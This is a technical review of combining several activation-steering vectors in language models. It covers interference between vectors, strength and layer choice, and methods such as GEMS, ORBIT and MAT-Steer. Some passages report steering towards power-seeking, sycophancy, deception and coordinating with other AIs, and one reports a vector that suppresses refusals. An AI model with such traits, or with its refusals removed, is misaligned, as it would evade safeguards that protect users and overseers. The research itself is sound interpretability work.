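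The order of the layers also determines which vectors the rule can protect. When Phi-3 gets a request without the instructions, the lowercase vector is added before the banned-word vector, so the rule can't correct for the banned-word vector. When the prompt contains the instructions, the best layer for the lowercase vector is 30, which comes after the banned-word vector's layer, so the rule can make that correction. But with these prompts the JSON vector is added at layer 6, so the rule can't correct for the brevity vector, which is added at layer 12.

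### The same strength at different depths

The residual stream vector usually gets longer as each layer adds to it, and so do the differences that researchers turn into steering vectors. If the steering vectors are scaled to length 1, adding one with strength c changes the residual stream by the same amount at any layer. At later layers, this change is smaller relative to both the residual stream and the shift that the instruction itself causes.

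This growth can be fast. For keyword vectors in Phi-3, Stolfo and colleagues found that the target-projection rule gave an average strength of about 42 at layer 26 and 52 at layer 28. In Gemma 2 2B, the average rose from about 55 at layer 22 to 74 at layer 24. A fixed strength of 60 in Gemma would be 9% above the rule's average at layer 22 and 19% below it at layer 24.

Vectors for writing style show a similar trend. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) set one strength per layer at about twice the average length of their unscaled vectors. That came to 4 at layer 16 and 8 at layer 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, and to 30 and 58 in Qwen2.5 7B, so the average length roughly doubled over four layers in both models. In Llama, using layer 20's strength of 8 at layer 16 would mean steering at four times the average vector length there,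 which could easily oversteer the model.

The best multiplier can depend on the layer, even though multiplying the unscaled vector compensates for its growing length. In their trait experiments, van der Weij and colleagues found that the best multiplier for increasing short-sightedness was 10 at layer 10 and 2 at layer 15. For opposition to immigration it fell from 3 to 1, while for wealth-seeking it was 1 at both layers. They tested widely spaced values, so the ratios are rough, but the same vector length evidently has different effects at different depths.

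Comparing one layer with several is complicated because the same strength can have a different relative size at each layer. If a researcher moves the brevity vector from layer 12 to layer 18 and keeps c = 20, the added vector is smaller relative to the state, and that alone may cause the brevity constraint to fail. Matching the target projections at each layer would be fairer than matching the strengths, though it would not guarantee an equal effect on the text.

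### Separation or a better layer?

A matched comparison would use the same vectors at equivalent strengths and change only whether they are added at the same layer. Two studies come fairly close to this, but both steer traits rather than verifiable instructions.

Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for three or four undesirable traits at once, including power-seeking and sycophancy. They either averaged the vectors into one or added each vector at its own fixed layer. They used the same range of multipliers for both methods and measured how steeply a trait's rating rose with the multiplier. They could compare the methods 28 times, across two models, seven traits and two ways of making the vectors.

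Adding the vectors at separate layers produced the steeper rise in 17 of the 28 comparisons. This included 11 of 14 in Llama but only 6 of 14 in Mistral, so the advantage depended heavily on the model. Averaging also put the merged vectors at a disadvantage, because with four traits each vector got only a quarter of the strength it had at its own layer.

This weaker strength explains only some of the results. For vectors averaged from contrasting responses in Llama, the slope for coordinating with other AIs was 0.074 with separate layers and 0.026 with the merged vector. If the effect is proportional to strength, a quarter of the strength should give a slope of about 0.019, so the merged vector did slightly better than expected. For power-seeking, the slope was 0.216 with separate layers and 0.026 with the merged vector, about half the expected 0.054. Interference could explain this shortfall,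 but so could the choice of layer, because the merged vector was added at a different layer from at least some of the separate ones.

Wicaksana and colleagues also tried changing each vector's layer while the model wrote. At each token, their method measured how far the recent states had moved towards each trait vector, relative to the other traits, and assigned each vector to a layer accordingly. It had the steepest slope of the three methods in 21 of the 28 comparisons. However, it also steered the prompt at every layer, and in an experiment on the four AI-risk traits, most of the gain came from that step. Changing the layers during the response significantly improved the slope in only one of four settings.

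Subbiah and colleagues more closely compared adding vectors at one layer with adding them at two. They made vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhyming and using emojis, and chose a strength and a layer, either 16 or 20, for each. They then combined styles in pairs. If both styles had the same best layer, the method that used separate layers moved the second vector down by one layer and kept its strength. The alternatives kept both vectors at the shared layer and either removed their overlap or averaged them.

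| Two writing styles at once (0–100) | Separate layers | Same layer, overlap removed | Same layer, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style score, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.9 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| Coherence, Qwen2.5 7B | 40.5 | 36.8 | 47.9 |
| Style score, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 56.5 | 52.3 |
| Coherence, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7 | 56.0 | 65.0 |

Adding the vectors at separate layers had no clear advantage over adding them at the same layer with their overlap removed. In both models, the style and coherence scores for these two methods differed by less than two standard errors. Averaging the vectors gave more coherent text, but it also halved the strength of each one. None of the three methods reached the researchers' coherence threshold of 75.

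If two styles had different best layers, all three methods put each vector at its own best layer and were therefore identical, so the differences in the table come only from pairs with the same best layer. Separation usually lets each vector use its best layer, but for these pairs it moved one vector away from that layer, while the same-layer methods kept both there. This may have hidden a small benefit of separation. Moving a vector by one layer is also weak evidence about larger gaps, such as the one between layers 12 and 18.

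Subbiah and colleagues got much more coherent text by scaling the vectors to length 1, averaging them and adding the result at one layer. They suggest that using separate layers may amplify both traits at once, while a shared layer lets the model balance them. A simpler explanation is that the averaged vectors steered the model less strongly. The shared multiplier added each of the two vectors at about the length of an average unscaled vector, whereas the search for individual strengths started with multipliers from 1 to 5.

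For format, length and keyword constraints, there is not even an approximate comparison of this kind. In the two-vector test by Stolfo and colleagues, the vectors were added at different layers, and each layer was the best one for its vector. Either fact could explain why both scores improved. Swapping the layers could separate these explanations, with brevity at layer 18 and lowercase at layer 12, and each vector extracted again at its new layer. The two vectors would be just as far apart, but neither would be at its best layer. If the combination then failed while each vector still worked alone at its new layer, the distance between the layers would not be enough to prevent interference.

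## How do steering strength and the number of vectors change interference?

Interference usually grows with steering strength, because a stronger vector has a larger cross-term with every other vector and increases the total push. Adding more vectors at the same strength also increases the total push and may oversteer the model, but lowering the strengths to compensate may leave some vectors too weak to work.

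There is little direct evidence on verifiable constraints. Stolfo and colleagues varied the strength of only one instruction vector at a time. Radevski and colleagues compared sums of two and three vectors, but joint success was already below 2% with two. The other experiments steer writing styles, behavioural traits, or properties such as safety and formality.

### One vector at different strengths

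Stolfo and colleagues tried the brevity vector at several strengths on the film-plot request mentioned earlier:

| Strength c | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 15 |
| 5 | 228 | 9 |
| 10 | 203 | 10 |
| 20 | 81 | 3 |
| 40 | 23 | 1 |

The answer gets shorter with each increase in c. Raising c from 5 to 10 removes 25 words and adds a sentence, while raising it from 10 to 20 removes 122 words. These answers are all to a single request, but larger strengths also shortened the answers to a set of 50 requests.

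The model responds unevenly to steering strength, so the same cross-term can matter a lot or hardly at all. Suppose a user wants at most 100 words and sets the brevity vector's strength to c = 20. A second vector with strength 50 and a cosine of −0.2 with the brevity vector reduces the shift along the brevity direction from 20 to 10. If the model then behaves as it would at c = 10, the answer has about 200 words, which exceeds the limit. With a cosine of +0.2, the shift is 30, and the answer probably has between 23 and 81 words, which meets the limit. At strength 10, the second vector would change the shift by only 2 with either cosine.

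Steering too strongly degrades the text, which limits the usable strength. In the repetitive all-capitals answer about a film villain, steering lowered the quality score from 1 to 0.4. Stolfo and colleagues saw such problems more often in Phi-3 and Mistral than in the Gemma models, so the limit seems to depend on the model. Their perplexity check guards against the worst cases, and they point out that a stricter threshold protects quality but can exclude settings that would make the model follow the instruction more often. Because the check tests each vector alone, two vectors that pass it could still produce broken text together.

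### How the total push grows

Suppose that k unit vectors all have the same strength c, and that every pair has the same cosine similarity r. The length of the total push is then:

‖c · (u₁ + … + uₖ)‖ = c · √(k + k(k − 1) · r)

Under the square root, each of the k vectors contributes 1 from its product with itself, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. With c = 20, this gives:

| Number of vectors | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
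|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 32 | 38 |
| 4 | 40 | 55 | 74 |
| 8 | 57 | 100 | 145 |

When the vectors are at right angles, the push grows with the square root of their number, so four vectors push twice as far as one. If the cosine r between them is positive, the push grows faster and is nearly proportional to the number of vectors when there are many. If r is negative, the vectors partly cancel and the push is shorter. But a large group of vectors can't all strongly oppose one another, because the squared length of their sum can't be negative. For four vectors, r can't be lower than −1/3.

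The sign of the strength also affects interference. Ogasawara and colleagues note that adding correlated vectors risks oversteering, while adding one and subtracting the other risks understeering. This is relevant to banned words because the usual way to ban a word is to subtract its inclusion vector. If a format vector and a word's inclusion vector have a cosine of 0.3 and both have strength 20, adding them moves the state by 26 along each direction. Subtracting the inclusion vector instead moves the state only 14 along the format direction and 14 away from the banned word.

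The formula also suggests why a strength chosen for one vector can be too high when others are present. Researchers often tune a vector by choosing the strength with the largest effect that still leaves the text coherent, which can be close to oversteering. Suppose a model stays coherent up to a total push of 50, and a researcher has tuned each of four perpendicular vectors to that strength. Any two together give a push of 71, and all four give 100. To bring the total back to 50, the researcher would have to reduce each strength to 35 for two vectors or 25 for four. With a cosine of 0.3 between each pair, the limit for four is about 18. If lowercase needs a strength of 30 to work, two vectors fit within the limit but four don't.

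A single limit on total push is a simplification, since a model may tolerate a long push in one direction better than in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) provides some evidence from a Gemma model steered with three nearly perpendicular autoencoder directions. Their sum was 1.724 times as long as a single direction, close to the √3 that the formula predicts. At one end of the range of strengths, the three directions together damaged the answers to control prompts in a way that a single direction at the same strength did not. Pushing the model equally far in five random directions occasionally damaged answers too, so a push of this length can do harm even if it has no particular meaning.

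Strengths tuned for each vector alone can still work in combination. Kang and colleagues reused their single-vector strengths when they combined a vector for output language with one for suppressing refusals. On average, the combination beat written instructions in all four of their models. These strengths may have been further from the point of oversteering, since a coarse grid doesn't necessarily include the highest strength that avoids it.

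### Writing styles, from one vector to four

Subbiah and colleagues tuned each of their 36 style vectors this way, choosing the layer and strength with the highest style score among settings with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. They tested each setting on five questions. They then combined the styles in pairs without retuning them, except in the two methods that average unit vectors, which use one shared strength.

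| Method for two styles | Drop in style score, Qwen2.5 7B | Coherence, Qwen2.5 7B | Drop in style score, Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned vectors averaged | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit vectors averaged, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit vectors averaged, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

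The drop is the difference from the single-style score, which averaged about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. Every method's score fell by at least a fifth, and the worst method's score fell by half.

The first two methods keep each style's tuned strength, apart from the overlap that the first one removes. The researchers had chosen each strength to keep coherence above 75, but with both methods it fell far below that. This fits the idea that strengths tuned separately can be too high in combination. However, some vectors had produced incoherent text even alone, especially in Qwen, so part of the problem existed before the vectors were combined.

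Averaging unit vectors has the opposite weakness, because halving each vector's strength can lower the style score even without interference. Separating this dilution from interference would require running each vector alone at half strength, which the study doesn't report. Dilution can't explain the drop when vectors were applied at separate layers, because each kept its full strength. Interference is a more likely cause there, although incoherence alone might also lower the style score.

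Combining two styles often lowered one style's score more than the other's. With the tuned vectors averaged in Llama, one style scored 61.9 on average and the other 42.8. In Qwen, averaging unit vectors at layer 20 caused the smallest drop overall, but the two styles still scored 63.0 and 49.7.

The researchers also combined up to four styles on PLUME, a benchmark of personalised summaries and emails. Each task comes with preferences meant to be compatible, such as a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book. GPT-4o rated how well the text matched each preference, from −2 to 2. Ratings fell for every method as the number of styles increased, and most methods scored zero or below with four styles.

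Coherence changed in different ways. The averages of unit vectors stayed coherent and even became more so as the researchers added styles, while the other methods became incoherent. The likely reason is that each added style makes the averaged steering gentler. In Llama at layer 20, the shared strength was 8, so the vectors had these strengths if they were at right angles:

| Number of styles | Strength of each vector | Total push |
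|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the shared strength as the number of styles grows. Doubling it to 16 for four styles would restore the total push to 8, but each vector would have a strength of only 4. Raising it to 32 would give each vector its original strength of 8, but the total push would be 16, so no value restores both. When the vectors overlap, each one also moves the state along the others' directions. This makes the problem less clear-cut, but the model may then express what the styles have in common rather than each style separately.

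The study used language models to rate all of these styles, including some that a program could check, such as bullet points or ampersands. The results are therefore about style and don't show how often a text would pass a strict format check, since these models could accept a text that a program would reject. A good email could also have too few ampersands to satisfy them.

### Two proposed causes of collapse

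In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) argues that steering with several vectors breaks a model for two independent reasons: repeated additions make the activations much longer than normal, and overlapping vectors weaken one another. Deng proposes a method that counteracts both.

Deng's experiments steer for three traits (empathy, accountability and minimalism) rather than verifiable instructions. Deng made each vector by comparing a statement of the trait with the same base prompt about a public relations crisis. The shared base prompt probably contributes to the high cosine similarities between the vectors (0.74 to 0.87).

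Deng added all three vectors to the attention output in 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B-Base and measured the model's perplexity on ordinary text, where a higher value means a worse prediction. Perplexity rose from 15 without steering to 22 at a strength of 0.05, 100 at 0.1 and 9,091 at 0.2. The damage from several vectors can evidently rise very suddenly with strength, at least when a method adds them at many layers.

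To find the causes, Deng ran two tests at a strength of 0.5, where perplexity exceeded 120,000. The first compared the length of the residual stream with and without steering. By layer 18, the steered state was 3.4 times as long as normal. The model also became much less certain about what to write, and the probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. The second test measured the cosine between the final state and each vector. The cosine was 0.64 to 0.66 when each vector was added alone and 0.38 to 0.43 when all three were added together.

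Both tests were run on a model that had already collapsed, so they can't show what caused the collapse as the strength increased. The first test is also specific to repeated injection. It made 36 additions, three in each of 12 layers, whereas Stolfo and colleagues add each vector only once. Their runs could still oversteer the model, but not necessarily through the same build-up in length.

Deng's explanation for the second result doesn't fit the geometry well. If three unit vectors have cosines of about 0.8 with one another, their sum has a cosine of about 0.93 with each of them. Adding all three should therefore leave the state nearly as well aligned with each vector as before, or even better. The measured alignment fell by more than a third. Overlap alone doesn't account for that drop, most of which probably came from how the later layers responded to the steering.

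The proposed method, GEMS, works on the attention output in each of the 12 layers. For each new token, it does the following:

1. It removes from each steering vector the part that lies along the current attention output or along an earlier steering vector.
2. It mixes the attention output with the resulting perpendicular vectors in fixed proportions, chosen so that the total length doesn't change.
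3. It makes the change largest in the middle layers and smaller towards either end of the range.

The proportions for the three traits are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. Together, the steering vectors therefore make up at most about 15% of the length of the attention output. Deng then removed parts of the method and tested the results on 50 school-level maths problems with the instruction-tuned model, and on ordinary text with the base model:

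| Version | Maths problems solved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 of 50 | 14.8 |
| Full method | 49 of 50 | 15.2 |
| Without removing overlap | 46 of 50 | 15.5 |
| Same strength in every layer | 48 of 50 | 16.1 |
| Applied to the whole layer's output | 2 of 50 | not reported |
| Plain addition | 2 of 50 | 25,173 |

The gain from 46 to 49 problems is too small to mean much, and three of the unsteered model's four failures were answers that hit the length limit. The large differences are more informative. Overlap alone did not make the model collapse, since the version that kept the overlap still solved 46 problems.

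The evidence that length is the other cause is weaker, because no version removes only the step that preserves length. Plain addition omits that step, but it also omits the removal of overlap and the variation between layers. Those two steps made little difference separately, so length control is the most plausible explanation, but the steps might have mattered in combination. Preserving length is not enough by itself, because the version applied to the whole layer's output preserved it and still failed.

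Deng attributes that failure to disruption of the feed-forward part of the layer, which stores factual knowledge. A larger push could also explain it, since the same proportions probably produce a bigger change when applied to the whole residual stream than to one attention output. The comparison with plain addition has a similar problem. Plain addition more than tripled the length of the state in the earlier test, while GEMS makes small changes that keep the length of each attention output constant. Some of GEMS's advantage may come from steering more gently. Comparing the two methods at equal steering effect would test this.

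Removing overlap affected how much of each vector remained. Two layers after the last injection, the change in the state had projections of 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30 on three perpendicular directions derived from the trait vectors. When overlap was not removed, the projections were 1.31, 0.29 and 0.27, so the first direction dominated. One trait also tended to overwhelm the others in the text, though Deng judged this by reading examples. These results suggest that overlap mainly affects which traits appear, while the size of the push determines whether the text remains usable.

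All these figures come from the base and instruction-tuned versions of one 4-billion-parameter model. Deng also tried the method on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and reports visible changes in the text but gives no scores.

### Changing the strength during the answer

Using each vector mainly in the parts of the answer where it is needed can reduce the total push without weakening every vector throughout. The target-projection rule already changes c from token to token, but only to reach the same projection at every token. Stolfo and colleagues say one limitation of their method is that its steering strength does not adapt during the answer.

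In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) studied such changes in Mistral 7B. They steered for output language, safety and formality, using vectors made from example answers rather than written instructions, and scored the results with classifiers. Of the three properties, only language is close to a verifiable constraint.

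They made a separate vector for each position in the answer by averaging over 30 pairs of prompts, each with four worked examples. They added the vectors to every attention head in every layer. Before combining properties, they compared three schedules for a single property:

- Start: steer only the first token.
- Fixed: use the same strength for every token.
- Diminishing: start at a maximum strength and lower it evenly to zero by the last token.

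For an answer of M tokens, the diminishing strength at token i is:

αᵢ = α_max · (1 − (i − 1) / (M − 1))

In a 101-token answer with a maximum strength of 2, the strength is 2 at the first token, 1 at the 51st and 0 at the last.

Steering only the first token almost never changed the language of the whole answer. When asked for two types of desert biome and steered towards Italian, the model began with "Due", the Italian word for "two", but continued with "to the arid climate", as if "Due" were the English word. A fixed strength of 1 produced a proper Italian answer, while a strength of 4 produced Italian words that made no sense together.

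The diminishing schedule kept most of the effect and made the text more fluent than a fixed schedule with the same maximum. The comparison somewhat favours the diminishing schedule, because its average strength is only half the maximum. Even so, reducing the strength makes sense for language, since the Italian already generated makes the model more likely to continue in Italian. For safety and formality, high strengths still made the text much less fluent. The best schedule and strength depended on the property, so a single setting for several vectors is hard to justify.

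Scalena and colleagues propose Dynamic Activation Composition, which sets a strength for each property at each token based on how much that property's steering vector shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. It does this without training a gate. If an answer is already in fluent Italian, for example, the Italian vector should change those probabilities very little, so the method can turn it down and leave more room for the safety vector. They report that the method kept all the selected properties strong while preserving fluency. This is encouraging evidence for adjusting the strengths separately, but it doesn't cover length, keywords or most kinds of format.

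Those constraints need steering at different times. Lowercase and a ban on commas apply to every token, so turning their vectors down too far could allow a violation near the end. A set closing phrase matters only at the end, where the diminishing schedule is weakest. A required word need appear only once, so steering toward it could stop once it appears. A method that uses only the next token's probabilities may also miss constraints on the whole answer, such as an exact number of sentences.

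### Keeping activations within their normal range

A different approach is to limit steering strength by comparing the steered state with states that occur naturally. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this for one behaviour at a time, including refusal and short-sightedness. None of its tasks combines vectors or uses verifiable constraints like those in IFEval.

The method first collects activations from prompts on which the model shows the behaviour and reduces them to the dimensions in which they vary most. It then measures an activation's distance from the centre of this group, adjusting for the group's greater spread in some directions, and sets a boundary at the distance within which 95% of the group falls. For each token at each suitable layer, it chooses the largest steering strength that keeps the activation inside the boundary. If no strength does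 so, it chooses the one that brings the activation closest.

In-Distribution Steering can choose a higher steering strength than the target-projection rule. In a simplified example with only one direction, suppose the group's average projection is 50 and its boundaries are 40 and 60. For a state with a projection of 10, the target-projection rule chooses a strength of 40 to reach the average, while In-Distribution Steering chooses 50 to reach the upper boundary.

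In tests of open-ended answers across six models, the method generally changed more answers than a fixed strength did, but perplexity was slightly higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected an average of 64% of the answers that had not shown the desired behaviour, while a fixed multiplier of 1 corrected 33%. Average perplexity was 4.6 with the method and 4.1 with the fixed multiplier.

Vogels and colleagues also tested MERA, which raises the projection to a set level and leaves the state alone if it is already there. MERA is close to the target-projection rule, but it never lowers a projection, and the researchers set its level using a separate spam-detection dataset. On the refusal task with Gemma 2 2B, MERA produced broken text with a perplexity of 18.1, compared with 7.9 for In-Distribution Steering. Adapting the strength by formula can therefore still oversteer the model if the target is unsuitable.

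The researchers attribute this collapse to MERA's larger steering strengths, which averaged 0.28, compared with 0.12 for their own method. But on the short-sightedness task, MERA averaged 0.28 and their method averaged 0.33, and both produced normal text. These strengths aren't fully comparable because they multiply vectors of different lengths, but they still show that one numerical limit on strength would not suit every vector.

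Running this method separately for each constraint would not be enough, because it chooses the largest allowed strength. That can leave the state at the boundary for the first constraint, where a small push from a second vector could take it outside. Setting the two strengths in turn would bring back the problem of order. A version for combined instructions could collect activations from prompts that contain all the instructions, then choose the strengths together so that the final state stays within the range of those activations.

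## Can a different way of combining vectors remove the interference?

Several replacements for plain addition reduce interference between vectors, but none removes it completely. The main experiments on these methods cover traits, tone, truthfulness and output language, rather than the mix of format, length and keyword constraints in IFEval. The best results come from training the vectors' strengths together for each combination, which is awkward for anyone who wants a reusable library of vectors.

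Such a library would hold one vector per instruction, and users would pick a few for each request. It is practical only if someone can add a vector without rebuilding the others. Radevski and colleagues object that orthogonality constraints, which push vectors towards right angles to each other, require developers to know all the behaviours in advance. Their objection applies to only some of the proposed methods.

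### Removing the overlap

Orthogonalisation makes two vectors perpendicular by removing from one of them the part that lies along the other. For unit vectors u₁ and u₂ with cosine similarity r, the second becomes:

u₂′ = u₂ − r · u₁

Adding u₂′ doesn't move the state along u₁, so that cross-term disappears. In a same-layer sum, however, this has the same effect as changing a strength:

c₁ · u₁ + c₂ · u₂′ = (c₁ − r · c₂) · u₁ + c₂ · u₂

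If r is 0.6 and both strengths are 20, orthogonalisation gives the same result as adding the original vectors with strengths of 8 and 20. So with fixed strengths at a single layer, retuning the strengths can produce any state that orthogonalisation can.

The removed part may also have carried some of the instruction. Suppose that u₁ stands for "be concise" and u₂ for "answer in one sentence", and that their cosine is 0.6 because both shorten the answer. How much of the second instruction survives depends on the direction that later layers respond to:

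| Direction that later layers use | Signal from u₂ | Signal from u₂′ |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to u₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Along u₂ | 1 | 0.64 |
| Along u₁ | 0.6 | 0 |

In the last case, the effect comes entirely from the shared part, and u₂′ has no effect at any strength. This may not matter while the concise vector is in the same run, since it supplies the shared part. But if the library stores u₂′ instead of u₂, a user who later applies the one-sentence constraint without the concise vector will see no effect. A library should therefore keep the original vectors and remove overlap only between those in use.

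The joint method of Ogasawara and colleagues leaves the vectors unchanged and gives the state one coordinate per vector:

x = x⊥ + z₁ · u₁ + z₂ · u₂

Here x⊥ is the part of the state perpendicular to both vectors, and z₁ and z₂ are the coordinates. The method sets each coordinate on a scale from −1 (typical of examples without the trait) to +1 (typical of examples with it). The researchers choose the ends of the scale by first steering with each vector alone and finding the range of strengths over which the trait's score rises steadily.

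Setting z₁ leaves z₂ unchanged, but raising z₁ by 10 still adds 10 · u₁ to the state. If r is 0.6, this moves the state by 6 along u₂. If later layers respond to the projection on u₂, this shift still affects them, which could explain why some sensitivity to the second trait remained in the researchers' tests.

They also measured each trait's range, which is how far its score moves as its own setting goes from −1 to +1 while the second trait stays fixed. These are the averages for the five most strongly overlapping pairs of traits in Llama 2 7B Chat:

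| Method | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Range, second trait at −1 | Range, second trait at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting projections in turn | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set second | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting the new coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

The new coordinates roughly double the range of plain addition, but most of that gain comes from setting a value instead of adding a fixed amount. Setting the projections in turn, which is close to the target-projection rule, achieves nearly the same range. Its sensitivity averages about 0.67 over the two positions, compared with 0.83 for the new coordinates. Orthogonalisation therefore treats the two traits equally but doesn't reduce their average sensitivity.

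These scores come from the model's logits for two possible answers. Ogasawara and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate written answers from 0 to 10 for three of these pairs. Depending on the second trait's setting, the average range was 1.95 or 2.79 with plain addition, 2.24 or 3.29 with the new coordinates, and only 0.09 or 0.16 with projections set in turn. The researchers call these results roughly similar to those from logits, but setting projections in turn barely changed the text, even though it did well on logits.

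Their replication in Qwen3-8B also had mixed results. With the second trait at −1, the new coordinates gave an average range of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for plain addition. With the second trait at +1, plain addition did better, at 0.62 compared with 0.38 for the new coordinates.

The goal of another experiment was to make Llama 2 warmer and less sycophantic. Warmth scored 61.5 without steering, 66.0 with the warmth vector alone and 26.5 with only the sycophancy vector subtracted. Adding the two changes in score predicts 31.0 for the combination, and plain addition of the vectors gave 30.0. By the strict definition, there was almost no interference, and the large drop in warmth was mostly a side effect of reducing sycophancy. The new coordinates raised warmth to 43.0 with the same reduction in sycophancy, which undid part of the side effect but still left the answers less warm than without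 steering.

The researchers think the interference occurs because the model's representations of low warmth and high sycophancy overlap in ways that the two vectors don't capture. Their training examples also included very few answers that were warm without being sycophantic, and changing the angle between the vectors can't make up for that.

### Rotating instead of adding

To avoid the damage that a long push can do, Ghasemi and colleagues rotate part of the state, which changes its direction but not its length. For each attribute, their method, ORBIT, takes two directions from contrasting examples. One is the average difference, as in ordinary steering, and the other is the main way in which individual differences vary around that average. All these directions together define a shared subspace, a small part of the activation space. At each response token, ORBIT does the following:

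1. It measures the state's projection on each attribute's average direction. If the projection is negative, its size becomes that attribute's weight. Otherwise the weight is zero.
2. It adds the average directions, multiplied by their weights, to get a target direction.
3. It turns the part of the state inside the shared subspace to point along the target, keeping its length, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

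Suppose two attributes have perpendicular directions, the state's projections on them are −3 and −4, and the state has no other component in the shared subspace. The part of the state inside the subspace then has length 5. With weights of 3 and 4, the rotation changes the projections to +3 and +4. Both attributes improve, and the length is still 5.

If the second projection is +4 instead, its weight is zero and the target points only along the first attribute. In the published pseudocode, the rotation then changes the projections to 5 and 0, erasing an attribute that was already present. The paper's description also allows rotation only in the active attribute's plane, which would avoid the problem in this example.

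Using zero as the dividing line could also be a problem for instruction vectors. If the projection on the lowercase direction is usually 30 without the instruction and 50 with it, ORBIT treats both states as already lowercase. The target-projection rule would add 20 to the state without the instruction to reach 50.

Rotation alone is often weak, so Ghasemi and colleagues offer an optional boost, a small push added after the rotation. With the boost, the length is no longer fixed. On pairs of traits in Qwen2.5 7B, the average trait rating was about 1.7 out of 10 without steering, 2.4 with rotation alone and 3.5 with a boost of standard size. Doubling the boost raised the rating to 4.1 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57 out of 100, so ORBIT can still oversteer a model.

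The main experiments combined up to three personality traits or conversational tones, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The average ratings for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| | Unsteered | Plain addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 |
| Three tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |
| Two traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |
| Three traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT had a clear advantage for traits but little or none for tones. Coherence was similar for both methods in this model. The researchers suggest that ORBIT does better on resistant traits such as deception because rotation can safely be used in every layer, while repeated additions build up.

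The ORBIT paper argues that its method improves all the targeted attributes, because the geometric gain was positive in every main setting. For three tones in Llama 3.2 3B, however, the gain was only 0.02, and on another measure the weakest tone fell by an average of 0.99 points, the same as with plain addition.

Two tests of ORBIT come close to a length constraint. In the first, which combined concise and expert tones, ORBIT raised the concise rating from 5.75 to 6.38 and the expert rating from 7.50 to 7.69. Averaging two separate rotations did almost as well, with 6.13 and 7.69. The second test used rotation without the boost to steer Llama 3 8B to be helpful, coherent and less verbose. Verbosity fell from 2.71 to 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 4, and neither of the other two ratings got worse. A language model judged the answers in both tests, so the results don't show whether ORBIT could keep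 an answer under 50 words.

### Training the strengths

A gate is a small trained function that calculates a vector's strength from the model's current state. It learns from examples when the vector is needed, and training gates jointly can make each one account for the other vectors. Dynamic Activation Composition also adjusts strengths as the model generates its answer, but without training.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train the gates and the vectors together. Their method, MAT-Steer, edits the output of the attention part of one layer. For an activation a and attribute t, the gate is:

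Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ · a + bₜ)

Here wₜ and bₜ are learned, and σ squeezes the result to a value between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each learned vector θₜ by its gate and adds the results to the activation:

a′ = a + Σₜ Gₜ(a) · θₜ

It then scales a′ back to the original length of a. Training makes the edited activations from undesirable answers resemble those from desirable ones. Three penalties limit conflicts:

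- The first discourages the gates from acting on answers that are already desirable.
- A sparsity penalty keeps the gates small on undesirable answers too, so that only a few vectors act on any one token.
- An orthogonality penalty adds up the squared cosines between the vectors, so a cosine of 0.6 costs 0.36 and a cosine of 0.1 only 0.01.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice datasets. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 61.9% on truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. The strongest earlier steering method in the comparison scored 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%. Each dataset tests one attribute, so these scores don't measure how often a single answer is truthful, harmless and unbiased. Of the parts of the method the researchers tried removing, removing sparsity hurt results most, so limiting where the vectors act may help more than making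 them perpendicular.

The edits are applied to the tokens of the question. This could matter for verifiable constraints, because a constraint such as a ban on commas has to hold for the whole answer.

Other teams have had trouble getting similar results from MAT-Steer. In a test by Ghasemi and colleagues on pairs of personality traits, MAT-Steer raised the average rating only from 1.42 to 1.51, compared with 3.08 for ORBIT. Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original data split, and their unsteered model already scored 89% on the toxicity dataset, so their results aren't comparable with the published ones. On all three datasets in their test, setting projections without removing overlap scored 1 to 5.5 points higher than setting the new coordinates.

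Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, also found MAT-Steer hard to tune, and its second attribute often had little effect. They caution that this doesn't show the method to be ineffective in general. Their own method keeps ordinary steering vectors fixed and trains only the gates. At each layer, the strength of a vector is:

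α = w · h + b

Here h is the current residual stream, and w and b are learned separately for each layer and attribute. Unlike a MAT-Steer gate, this gate can produce a negative strength, which subtracts the vector.

The researchers first train each attribute's gates alone, using texts that show the attribute. A penalty keeps the strengths near the best constant value, since otherwise the gates may learn to do almost nothing. The researchers then train the gates for a whole combination on texts that show all its attributes, with all the vectors active. A gate for formality, for example, then learns from states that the German vector has already changed, which doesn't happen when it is trained alone.

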